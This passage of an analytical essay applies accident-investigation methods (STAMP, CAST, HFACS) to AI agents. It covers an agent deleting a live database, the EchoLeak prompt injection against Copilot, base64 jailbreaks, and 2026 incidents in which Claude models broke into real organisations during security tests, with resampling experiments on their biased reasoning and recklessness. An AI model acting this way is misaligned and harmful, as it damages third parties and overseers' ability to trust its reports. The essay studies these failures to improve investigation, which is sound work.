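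The analyst waits until this point to ask why the unsafe action might occur. An investigator using the five whys might find that customers lost their orders because the agent deleted a database, that the agent deleted it because its name contained "test", and that the engineers gave it the wrong name because they were in a hurry. These findings are all true, but they lead only to a rule about naming databases.

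With STAMP, the investigator would also ask what feedback could have shown the agent that the database was live. If the list gave names and dates but no current connections, a more careful agent might have made the same mistake. The engineer had authority to stop the agent, but perhaps learned of the deletion only from a summary that listed "three unused test databases" as removed, which reads like success. The migration team and the agent could both change the same database, so the investigator would ask how either could learn what the other was doing. The platform team might have set the permissions when agents worked only on test systems. The developer might already have heard of similar mix-ups at other companies.

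Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which such questions changed the remedy. Pilots kept breaking the pedals in a university's flight simulator, though the same pedals did not break in the aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce how an aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the missing feedback to the software, rather than retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

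### How CAST examines a decision

A CAST investigator records each controller's safety responsibilities, unsafe actions, mistaken beliefs and circumstances. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* examines the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, where the crew took off from a runway too short for their aircraft.

The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22, did not check their compass heading against the runway, and held a 40-second conversation unrelated to the flight, which the rules prohibited. They believed they were on the right runway and that their airport chart was accurate, but construction had changed the taxi route and the chart did not show it. The missing runway lights did not alarm them because they believed lights were out all over the airport.

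The analysis then turns to the airline and the aviation authority. The airline had received a notice about the airport by fax but left it out of the crew's flight papers, and it had no procedure for confirming the runway. One tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. The authority had said two people should do those jobs, but only orally, and its managers believed limiting overtime had nothing to do with safety. An inquiry that looked only at the cockpit would have missed most of what the airline and the authority could change.

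This thoroughness takes time, although Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They teach the method, so their judgment needs independent support. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) also reports that a newer, more formal way to build the scenarios often catches unknown flaws but takes longer to teach because of its extra steps and rules. A software company that wants to finish its postmortem within a week may reserve such an analysis for its worst incidents.

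### Acting correctly for the wrong world

If orders-test-2 had been what its name suggested, deleting it would have been correct. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) examines this kind of error in "literal-minded" automation, which cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is actually in. It takes actions that fit the model but cause harm in reality. Dekker and Woods write that people have warned of this for more than 70 years, but that the risk is growing as organizations deploy increasingly autonomous systems. In the title, "strong" refers to the authority that people have delegated to the automation, and "silent" to how little it reveals about what it is doing.

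The 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw is an example. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software looked for signs that the aircraft had landed. According to Thomas (2018), these were a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear leg and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In Warsaw, a crosswind landing brought one side down first, and the wheels skimmed over the wet runway. The software worked as designed, but it treated the aircraft as still in flight. The wheel brakes did not engage for four seconds, nor reverse thrust for nine. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to two tons.

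An agent can make the same kind of error through a much wider range of actions. In 2026, for example, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests whose instructions described a simulation. But the comparison with Warsaw is limited, because the Airbus software could use only the signs its designers had chosen, while the ticket company's agent could perhaps have checked whether anyone was using the database. If it could have checked and did not, better feedback might not have prevented the deletion.

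Agents usually produce pages of text as they work, but an engineer who reads only the final summary learns about the deletion too late to stop it.

### The outages of November 2026

AI can also change working conditions when no agent acts. Over six days in November 2026, a series of failures hit large American organizations. Microsoft's email service failed on November 12. The longest nationwide halt to departing flights since the attacks of September 2001 followed on November 13. Customers of several large banks lost access to their accounts on November 16, and on November 17 Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the companies and agencies gave unremarkable explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

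Reporters then found a possible common factor. The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous sources, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix security flaws that AI models had found. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) includes both this report and an explanation from Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter. She wrote that AI had tripled the rate at which people find software flaws, and that attackers now exploit flaws so early that organizations feel enormous pressure to patch (install corrections) faster. Hurried patches are more likely to break something. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who described organizations pushing through many patches at once, "more than the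 system was designed for".

If this account is right, it fits the system-condition view better than either alternative. An investigator taking the tool view might stop at the engineer who released a faulty update, and one taking the actor view would find no agent whose decision they could examine. An investigator using Rasmussen's model would look at the pressure that shortened testing. In STAMP's terms, a team that shortens testing releases a patch before it gets the feedback it needs. Possible remedies include ranking flaws by urgency, releasing patches in stages, and finding a way to reverse each patch quickly.

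The evidence that patches caused the outages is weaker than some headlines imply. It rests on anonymous accounts of what bank executives and the NSA told Congress, and both had reason to prefer an explanation in which they were fixing security flaws. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, was vaguer. He said he was 98 percent certain that the cause was not a cyberattack, and spoke of "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems". *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) attributes only some of the outages to patches.

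Perrow's complaint about conditions A and B applies here. Many organizations presumably patched in a hurry that month and stayed online. Nobody can say how much the hurry added to the risk without knowing how many did so and how often patches fail in a normal month.

### What happens to the agent's choices

Critics of the system-condition view worry that the agent's choice is overlooked in a long list of conditions. The ticket company could make its own databases safer by correcting the name, improving the feedback and narrowing the permissions. But another company may be running the same model with different permissions and databases, and the model might again delete something without checking whether it was in use.

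Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) uses the 1984 Bhopal disaster to show how one person's decision can turn out to be a minor cause of an accident. Water entered a tank at a pesticide plant and toxic gas escaped, killing at least 2,000 people. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without the safety disk that should have backed up the valves. Leveson calls the worker "only a minor and somewhat irrelevant player". Managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, the plant's other defenses were broken or too small, and cost-cutting had removed the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Leveson argues that, with the plant in that state, something else would have triggered an accident even if the disk had been in place.

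That reasoning is more persuasive about a worker, whose habits affect one plant, than about a model, whose tendencies are present wherever its developer has sold it. Another of Leveson's cases fits an agent better. In 1972, a cargo door on a DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilot landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and did not correct the underlying design. In 1974, the same kind of failure brought down another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. Leveson uses the case to show the danger of blaming the person nearest the event. It also shows the danger of treating a flaw in a widely sold product as a local problem. Investigators do this with an agent if they examine only the deployer's permissions and procedures, and not the model.

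Defenders of STAMP can reply that the method already covers the agent's decisions. In CAST, analysts examine each controller individually, and Thomas's diagram of the causes of unsafe control actions includes flaws in the controller's decision-making as well as in its process model. The developer also belongs in the control structure as a controller, because it shapes the agent through training and needs feedback about the agent's failures. A complete analysis would therefore cover why the model tends to delete without checking and whether news of the incident would reach the people who could retrain it.

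This answers the objection to the method, but investigators may still find the agent's part hard to examine. A deployer usually cannot see how the developer trained the model, so that part of the analysis may stay nearly empty unless the developer cooperates. The habits that protect people from unfair blame can also mislead investigators. MIT's course notes tell them to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. Investigators can reasonably start from that assumption with pilots, whose training and motives they broadly understand, but they have less reason to do so with a trained model.

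Suppose the ticket company's log shows that the agent did check, found 40 open connections to orders-test-2, and deleted it anyway. The agent already had the feedback that an investigator would have recommended adding. An investigator using STAMP can record this as a flaw in the control algorithm, but one who expects every bad action to follow from missing information may keep looking for a missing signal.

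## The case for treating the agent as an actor

On the actor view, the investigator makes a separate finding about the agent's choice to delete the database despite its 40 open connections. The investigator still reports the misleading name, the hurried migration and the broad permissions, but also works out what information the agent had, how it interpreted it, how it chose among its options and how it carried out the choice. Each step is part of the causal chain, because a different result at any one of them could have saved the customers' orders.

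An investigator can treat the agent as an actor without claiming that it was conscious, meant harm or deserves blame. The statement that the agent requested the connections, received 40 and then issued the delete command describes only inputs and outputs in the log. The agent counts as an actor only if its instructions left the action open, and the instructions in Google's disk-erasing script did not. The ticket company's agent could have deleted the database, left it alone or asked the engineer, and neither its task nor its permissions determined which it did.

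### What aviation did about pilot error

Aviation investigators faced a similar problem with pilots. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) cite estimates that human error contributes to 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents. They thought Reason's Swiss cheese model had transformed the study of accidents, but objected that he never defined the holes, which left investigators unsure what to look for. They developed their own system, HFACS, from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and later refined it with data from other military and civil agencies.

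HFACS sorts causes into four levels. Unsafe acts, such as a pilot's failure to scan the instruments, are closest to the accident. The second level is preconditions, including fatigue, illness and poor communication in the cockpit. The third is unsafe supervision, such as a manager pairing two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather. The fourth is organizational influences, such as cuts to the training budget.

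Unsafe acts are either errors or willful departures from the rules, called violations. Shappell and Wiegmann divide errors into three types. Skill-based errors are lapses of attention, memory or technique in well-practiced actions. Decision errors are plans that are carried out as intended but do not suit the situation. Perceptual errors are wrong responses to misleading impressions.

The HFACS definition of a perceptual error separates a misleading impression from the response to it. Pilots who approach a runway at night over dark, featureless ground tend to believe they are higher than they are. This illusion is a precondition, and the error is the pilot's response, since pilots learn to trust their instruments in such conditions. An investigator at the ticket company could likewise separate the misleading name "orders-test-2" from the fact that the agent deleted the database without checking.

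### A framework for agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) apply this kind of analysis to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They use HFACS as their example of how a safety-critical industry classifies causes, and they propose three groups of factors.

System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and they stay the same wherever it works. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every use) and scaffolding (the code around the model). Users who reward agreeable answers over correct ones, for example, can teach a model to flatter. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had combined badly. The following month, a system prompt change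 led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Faulty scaffolding can pass a coding agent only some of the error messages, so that the agent never corrects the bug.

Contextual factors are specific to the task. The task may be vague, allow too little time or money, or conflict with other instructions. Tools may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be inaccessible, unclear, wrong or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally gives good advice based on a customer's order history, but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks access to that history.

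The third group, cognitive errors, is closest to the harm. These are breakdowns in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, caused by system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, a payment company, to a web application. The table compares their example with the ticket company's deletion.

| Kind of error | Adding payments to a web application | Deleting the ticket company's database |
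|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooks existing code that handles certain requests and plans a duplicate | The agent never looks at the list of open connections |
| Understanding | It misunderstands subscriptions and so writes no code for recurring bills | It sees 40 connections and takes them for leftover test traffic |
| Decision-making | It builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer one | It recognizes live customers but puts freeing storage first |
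| Action execution | It leaves out proper handling of errors | It picks a real leftover but mistypes the name in the command |

The ticket company loses the same orders in all four cases, but the fixes differ. Showing open connections beside each database name would help with the first error but not the third, which calls for retraining or for a block on deleting databases in use. A check that the command matches the plan would catch only the fourth error. According to the log, the agent had the connection list and named the database it meant to delete, so the investigator can concentrate on the second and third.

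Labels this broad need more precise tests, and *AgentRx* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent failed, provides them in a checklist. A reviewer who suspects that the agent invented information first identifies the exact claim that it made up, altered or left out. The error counts only if the agent relied on that claim in choosing an action or reaching the wrong conclusion.

Ezell and colleagues' framework omits two categories that its predecessors include. The first is violations, which HFACS treats separately from errors. Without that category, Anthropic's finding that its models pursued their tasks recklessly in the 2026 break-ins would have to go under decision-making, alongside honest misjudgments. The second is teamwork. The framework's four cognitive headings come from a method for analyzing operators' errors in nuclear plants, and a literature review for the US Nuclear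 Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists teamwork as a fifth function. Its omission matters because many failures occur between an agent and the people around it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched two public databases, which together held 3,754 records including some duplicates, and identified 695 such incidents.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and when Copilot read it, Copilot could reveal the user's confidential information without the user doing anything. Planting text that an agent will read and treat as a command is called prompt injection. Researchers found and reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

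Ezell and colleagues note, among the system factors, that Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious text or stop the confidential information from getting out. The main contextual factor was that Copilot could read an inbox that any stranger can send mail to. For the cognitive error, they suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have recognized those commands as malicious and complied anyway.

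This last question matters even to an investigator who views the agent as a tool, because better filters may not close the hole. Attackers reword their messages, and a filter stops only what it recognizes. If Copilot could not distinguish an outsider's instructions from its user's, the lasting repair is to mark outside text so that the model treats it only as information. If it could distinguish them and followed the outsider's anyway, marking the text would achieve little, and the developer would need to change how the model responds to such commands. The public advisories omit the details that outsiders would need to determine which happened, or whether Microsoft's fix covers similar attacks. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to keep the logs, reasoning traces and change records that would settle the matter.

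### No field for a wrong inference

A postmortem can omit the agent's part in an incident because the form has no place for it. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* describes an outage on the writer's team. A queue of jobs had stalled, and an agent consulted the runbook, the team's written instructions for known faults. It matched the symptoms to the wrong fault and ran the recovery script for that fault. The runbook was correct, but the engineer who wrote the postmortem had to put something under "Root Cause" and wrote that the runbook was incorrect. The resulting plan was to tighten the runbook's wording and add a confirmation prompt to the script.

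The writer proposes four additional fields: what the agent inferred, what it should have inferred, which signal it missed, and what change to its information or tools would have led it to the right answer. In the sample entry, the agent diagnosed a deadlock, in which programs wait on each other indefinitely, but the program that supplied the jobs had actually stopped sending them. None of the agent's tools showed whether that program was still running, so the remedy is to add that signal to the tool it uses for diagnosing queues.

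The last two fields still assume that the agent lacked something. They would not help the ticket company's investigator, because the company's agent already had the list of connections. The writer covers such cases by sorting causes into failures of the agent, its tools, its data, and the handoff between agent and human. In an agent failure, the agent had the right information and tools but made the wrong plan. The team responds by adding the case to the tests it runs on new versions of the model and aiming for a lower failure rate, since no single correction will bring the rate to zero.

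The evidence is one outage and the writer's impression of other teams. The writer also weakens the argument by dismissing the confirmation prompt as useless but later recommending human approval for any recovery plan that would empty a database table. A prompt might well have stopped the wrong script. But the team would not have learned from it that its agent misdiagnoses stalled queues, and the agent could make the same mistake again with a script that has no prompt.

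Classifications built from larger samples may have a similar gap. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorted 385 faults in agent software into 34 types and asked practitioners whether these covered the faults they had seen. About 84 percent said yes, but some suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents. A wrong diagnosis from a correct runbook is arguably a failure of meaning.

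Recording the agent's inference can also protect people from unfair blame. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that when an incident record contains only the final action, investigators may blame a user's instruction even though the decisive input was untrustworthy data from a tool. In the queue incident, the blame fell on whoever had written the runbook.

### Duties without personhood

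Some lawyers would go further than finding that an agent caused an incident. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly. They would also require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They have in mind agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

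O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an agent as a "legal actor", meaning that the law would attribute actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, whereas a legal person also has rights. They argue that rights and duties can exist separately. The law protects children and comatose people while demanding less of them than of most adults, or nothing at all, and an entity could likewise have duties without rights. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of duties without rights, and they reject it as a model.

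They also answer the objection that an agent is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber rather than the knife. They reply that if a knife could sense that someone meant to kill with it, and could pull back its blade, the law could reasonably demand that it do so. An agent that can reason about the law and adjust its actions is more like that knife than an ordinary one. They add that this would not excuse developers and users, whose duties would include making sure their agents follow the law.

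Many offenses depend on intent or knowledge, which critics say an AI system cannot have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that much of what the law means by intention is a disposition to pursue a goal, which an agent may well have. Courts could also use outward signs, for example by treating an agent as "knowing" whatever information was in its input. Under that rule, the ticket company's agent would have known about the 40 connections. Another approach, close to the substitution test, is to drop the mental element and ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

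Employer liability is a practical reason to give agents legal duties. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrongful act. If an agent has no duty to breach, a court has no wrongful act to attribute to the company that uses it. Recognizing the agent as an actor could therefore make it easier to hold the company liable.

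Two other works question parts of the plan. *Operational Agency* (2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is property and has no legal duties, and proposes using the way the system operated as evidence of human fault. This would give courts a reason to study an agent's decisions closely without assigning it duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) doubts that developers can simply build in obedience, because nobody can reduce a trained model's behavior to fixed rules.

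Incident investigators do not have to wait for this dispute to end, because the agent's choice contributed to the loss of the orders whether or not a court would recognize a duty. But they need a standard, because calling an action an error implies that the agent should have done something else. For now, they have to take that standard from the task, the deployer's policies and the developer's published rules for the model. These sources may not cover the point, or may contradict one another.

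### Whether "agent error" would end the inquiry

Investigators could once stop early by citing "pilot error", and they could do the same with "agent error". Shappell and Wiegmann wrote that most investigations had concentrated on the crew and so found most of the causes there. They compared this to studying a fever without looking for the disease. A company may find it even easier to stop at an agent, since nobody has to defend a colleague and the fault seems to be the developer's.

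*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes this objection about AI safety rules in general. People produced a model's training data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its tests, so its judgment largely comes from them. In Singhal's view, people who say that a model "went rogue" are describing a failure of human judgment as something the machine did. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system they had little control over. Singhal sees the reverse here, with the machine taking the blame instead of the people behind it.

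The objection is a reason not to treat the model as the only cause, which the actor view does not do. Singhal accepts that a model may be "a causal actor", and also points out that one flawed guideline for ranking outputs can affect every deployment of a model. People usually start looking for such a guideline after someone notices what the model got wrong. If the ticket company's report mentions only permissions, the developer has no reason to look for a flawed guideline.

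Still, investigators may not use all of a good classification. HFACS partly addresses this by making them look further up the hierarchy. When they find a routine violation, meaning habitual rule-breaking that superiors tolerate, they must identify who failed to enforce the rule. An organization could similarly bar reviewers from closing a report on an agent error until they name the system or contextual factors behind it, or the records needed to find those factors.

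Even with that rule, a review using the framework of Ezell and colleagues could overlook the role of supervisors and managers. The framework's three groups do not cover supervision or management, the top two levels of HFACS. A reviewer could list "excessive tool access" as a contextual factor without asking who granted the access or what deadline that person faced. Deployers who use the framework should add those two levels back.

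### Whether human categories fit a model

Terms such as "observation" and "understanding" come from the study of people and may describe a model badly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against reading the text a model produces before its answer as a record of thought. The developers of DeepSeek's R1 model highlighted an "aha" in the middle of its working, as if it had suddenly seen the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no such inner state to change, and that the only difference at the next step is one more word in its input. They also survey tests of whether such text leads logically to the answer, and conclude that it often does not.

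Fluent language makes it tempting to credit an agent with human capacities, because people are used to hearing such language from other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting gap between the human capacities a system seems to have and the evidence that it has them. O'Keefe expects that agents may come to copy themselves, erase their own memories and deal with hundreds of people at once, which would make them harder to compare with a human employee.

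Ezell and colleagues anticipate the objection. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behavior and write that the categories "suggest hypotheses" without implying "a human-like mental state". They do not assume that an agent works through the four steps, and they expect to revise the framework as researchers learn more.

This reply is sound as long as investigators go on to test the hypotheses, and one of the framework's own examples shows why they need to. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when a user encodes it in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, because the model does not recognize the request as malicious. But the model has to decode the request to carry it out, so in one sense it understood the words. Perhaps the developer's safety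 training contained too few encoded requests for the refusals to carry over. That explanation points to a system factor and a fairly specific repair, but a reviewer who had already written "failure of understanding" might never consider it.

Some categories also rest on firmer evidence than others. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because a tool call has a meaning outside the model. A command to delete a database deletes it, whatever text came before. From the tool calls and their results, the ticket company can establish that its agent requested the connections, received 40 and deleted the database. It is harder to establish whether the agent mistook the connections for test traffic or recognized them as customers and deleted the database anyway, since the evidence is mostly in the text between the calls. The company could run the decision again many times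 with the connections labeled as live customers. If the agent then stopped deleting the database, it had probably misread the list. If it still deleted the database, clearer information would not have saved the orders.

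## The Claude break-ins of 2026 and the two explanations given for them

Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on real incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. In July 2026 the company attributed the break-ins mostly to the way people had set up the tests, and in September it added that the models themselves had behaved badly. The two accounts bear on how to separate an agent's disposition (its tendency to act in a certain way) from the circumstances in which it acted, a problem that anyone investigating an agent will face.

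### The July explanation

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Among about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents, each involving a different model.

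Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its fictional target. It found a real company of the same name, recognized that the company was real, and took data from it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one victim's credentials to enter a security company's systems. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's system, realized that the company was real, and stopped.

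Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup in which a model runs, and an alignment failure means the model doesn't act as its developers intend. The instructions had told the models they were offline, so Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The company cited blameless postmortem culture and promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

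That is a sound way to choose the first repairs. Anthropic and Irregular could check every connection, watch the test logs and tell the model which systems were in scope, regardless of what had gone on in the model. But accepting responsibility for the repairs is not evidence of what caused the break-ins. Anthropic's causal claim depended on what the models had believed, and its evidence for those beliefs was mostly text the models had written while working. The company did add that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

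### The September explanation

On September 9 Anthropic published a much longer assessment. It included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The July search had missed it, and staff came across it while gathering transcripts for an outside review. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

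Anthropic now described two flaws in the models. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The second was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish the task even when that could do harm. The company also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them "solely on what Claude said it believed".

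Anthropic still held to the operational explanation, that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. But it had changed its view of whether the models' false belief was enough to explain the rest. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were simulations, then evidence that they were real should have made it stop, which Anthropic could test.

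### How resampling works

The test is called resampling. Investigators start with the transcript of the incident, which records everything the model read, wrote and did. They cut it off just before the decision they are studying and change one thing in what remains, such as the result of a command. They give the edited transcript to the same model and let it continue. A model's output varies from run to run, so they repeat this many times, and they also rerun the unedited transcript for comparison. A second model reads each continuation and records whether the harmful action occurred. If the action is much rarer after the edit, what the investigators changed probably affects the decision.

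The reruns touch no real system. When a continuation lasts several steps, another Claude model invents the results of the commands. This keeps the experiment safe but makes it less faithful, because invented results may look subtly wrong to the model under test.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of inquiry "model forensics". A harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had a benign reason.

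### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two points in its run of nearly 1,900 actions. At action 58 the model was exploring and had done no harm, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The investigators added signs that the surrounding internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates. At action 67, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against systems outside the exercise stayed near 45%. The signs made no significant difference to what it did from action 58 either. One continuation read "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

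These results count heavily against the July explanation. The model's statements about its surroundings may have had little to do with its actions, or it may have believed the target was real and gone ahead anyway. In either case, it resembles the ticket company's agent, which had the list of open connections and still deleted the database. Ordinary improvements to the information it had would not have prevented the harm.

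A blunter edit did work. Anthropic added one line to a command's output, stating that the machine at the other end was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its view of its surroundings therefore did matter when the evidence left no room for another reading. But the model may have treated such a pointed line as a hint about what it was allowed to do, in which case the result reveals more about how it follows instructions than about how it weighs evidence.

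In a separate test of instructions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. A deployer who writes limits into an agent's instructions at the start of a long task should not assume that the agent will follow them as reliably hours later.

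### How it read the evidence

The case for biased reasoning rests partly on a comparison between Mythos 5 and fresh copies of itself. Anthropic showed the copies the command results from the incident one at a time, without the surrounding story, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labeled the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation after 72% and did not raise the question after the remaining 27%.

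The gap is striking, but part of it has innocent explanations. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the model during its run, so the cases where the model said nothing should not count as misreadings. The instructions had also told Mythos 5 that it was offline, and even a careful person who had been told that would read an ambiguous result differently. A second comparison addresses the first point, because it covers a part of the run in which the research model was deliberately testing whether its internet was real. The model classed 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a fresh copy classed 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

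Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, when it had done the least harm, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. It later rose to about 40% just after the scaffolding replaced the long transcript with a summary, so how the scaffolding managed the model's memory also affected its answers.

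Other questions produced more inconsistency. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

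Anthropic says it trusts such answers, and the model's written reasoning, more than resampling, because researchers have the most practice at interpreting them. For a question about causes, resampling seems more trustworthy, because investigators change something and see whether the action changes. The model's answers changed with the wording of the question, and they are at best testimony about why it acted. Anthropic also looked for doubts in the model's internal activity, using tools that translate it into words, but regarded those results as inconclusive on their own.

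### The substitution test as an experiment

Resampling also let Anthropic run a substitution test by measuring models' choices instead of asking for colleagues' opinions. The company placed nine Claude models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and counted how often each one declined to take the next step. Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns, the lowest rate of the nine. Two newer models declined far more often, Claude Opus 5 every time and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. If other models from the same developer count as comparable colleagues, the test points to something particular to Mythos 5.

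The other incidents complicate this. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbors on the network, Opus 5 and the research model itself almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Opus 5 was therefore the safest choice in one situation and among the worst in another. Either result alone would mislead an investigator who assumes that a model is equally reckless in every job. The experiment measures how a given model responds to a given situation. Investigators can separate disposition from circumstances in the sense that they can hold one constant while varying the other, but they can't add the two up afterward as if they were independent contributions.

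Anthropic points out that the comparison is weak because each model continued another model's transcript for only one turn. A model working from the start might never have reached that point, or might have declined once and gone ahead 50 actions later.

Resampling can also show whether an outcome was typical. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the research model, its most recent, had stopped without prompting when it recognized a real company. In September, Anthropic reran the model from that moment, for up to ten actions at a time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. Anthropic notes that the model might have stopped later, since it has many chances to stop during a run. But the newest model had seemed the best behaved in July partly by chance. Reviewers of an ordinary outage can also mistake a chance outcome for typical behavior when they judge an agent by a single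 run.

### Four incidents with different causes

The experiments also indicate that the models went wrong for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company, so adding a registration record for a long-established business made no difference. It acted against the company in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had assumed that it had permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns.

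The research model, by contrast, couldn't finish its task because its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it had no approved way to quit. When Anthropic edited the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing the target in every rerun. When Anthropic offered the same exit later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of reruns.

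The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and gave the command to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also gained control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information, so the broken command doesn't account for everything it did.

| Model | What the surroundings contributed, besides the open connection | What changed the model's behavior in reruns |
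|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Instructions that named no limits on where to look | A flat statement that the host was real, or a very recent reminder of scope |
| Research model | A target that shut down and no approved way to quit | Permission to quit, given early |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company with the fictional target's name | A notice that access was forbidden |
| Early Opus 4.6 | A quit command that did not work | Anthropic has not resampled this incident |

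An organization that used one explanation for all four incidents would make some wrong fixes. Clearer warnings that a system is real would not have changed Opus 4.7's behavior, and a working exit might have prevented the harm in two of the incidents without any change to a model.

### Whether both causes were necessary

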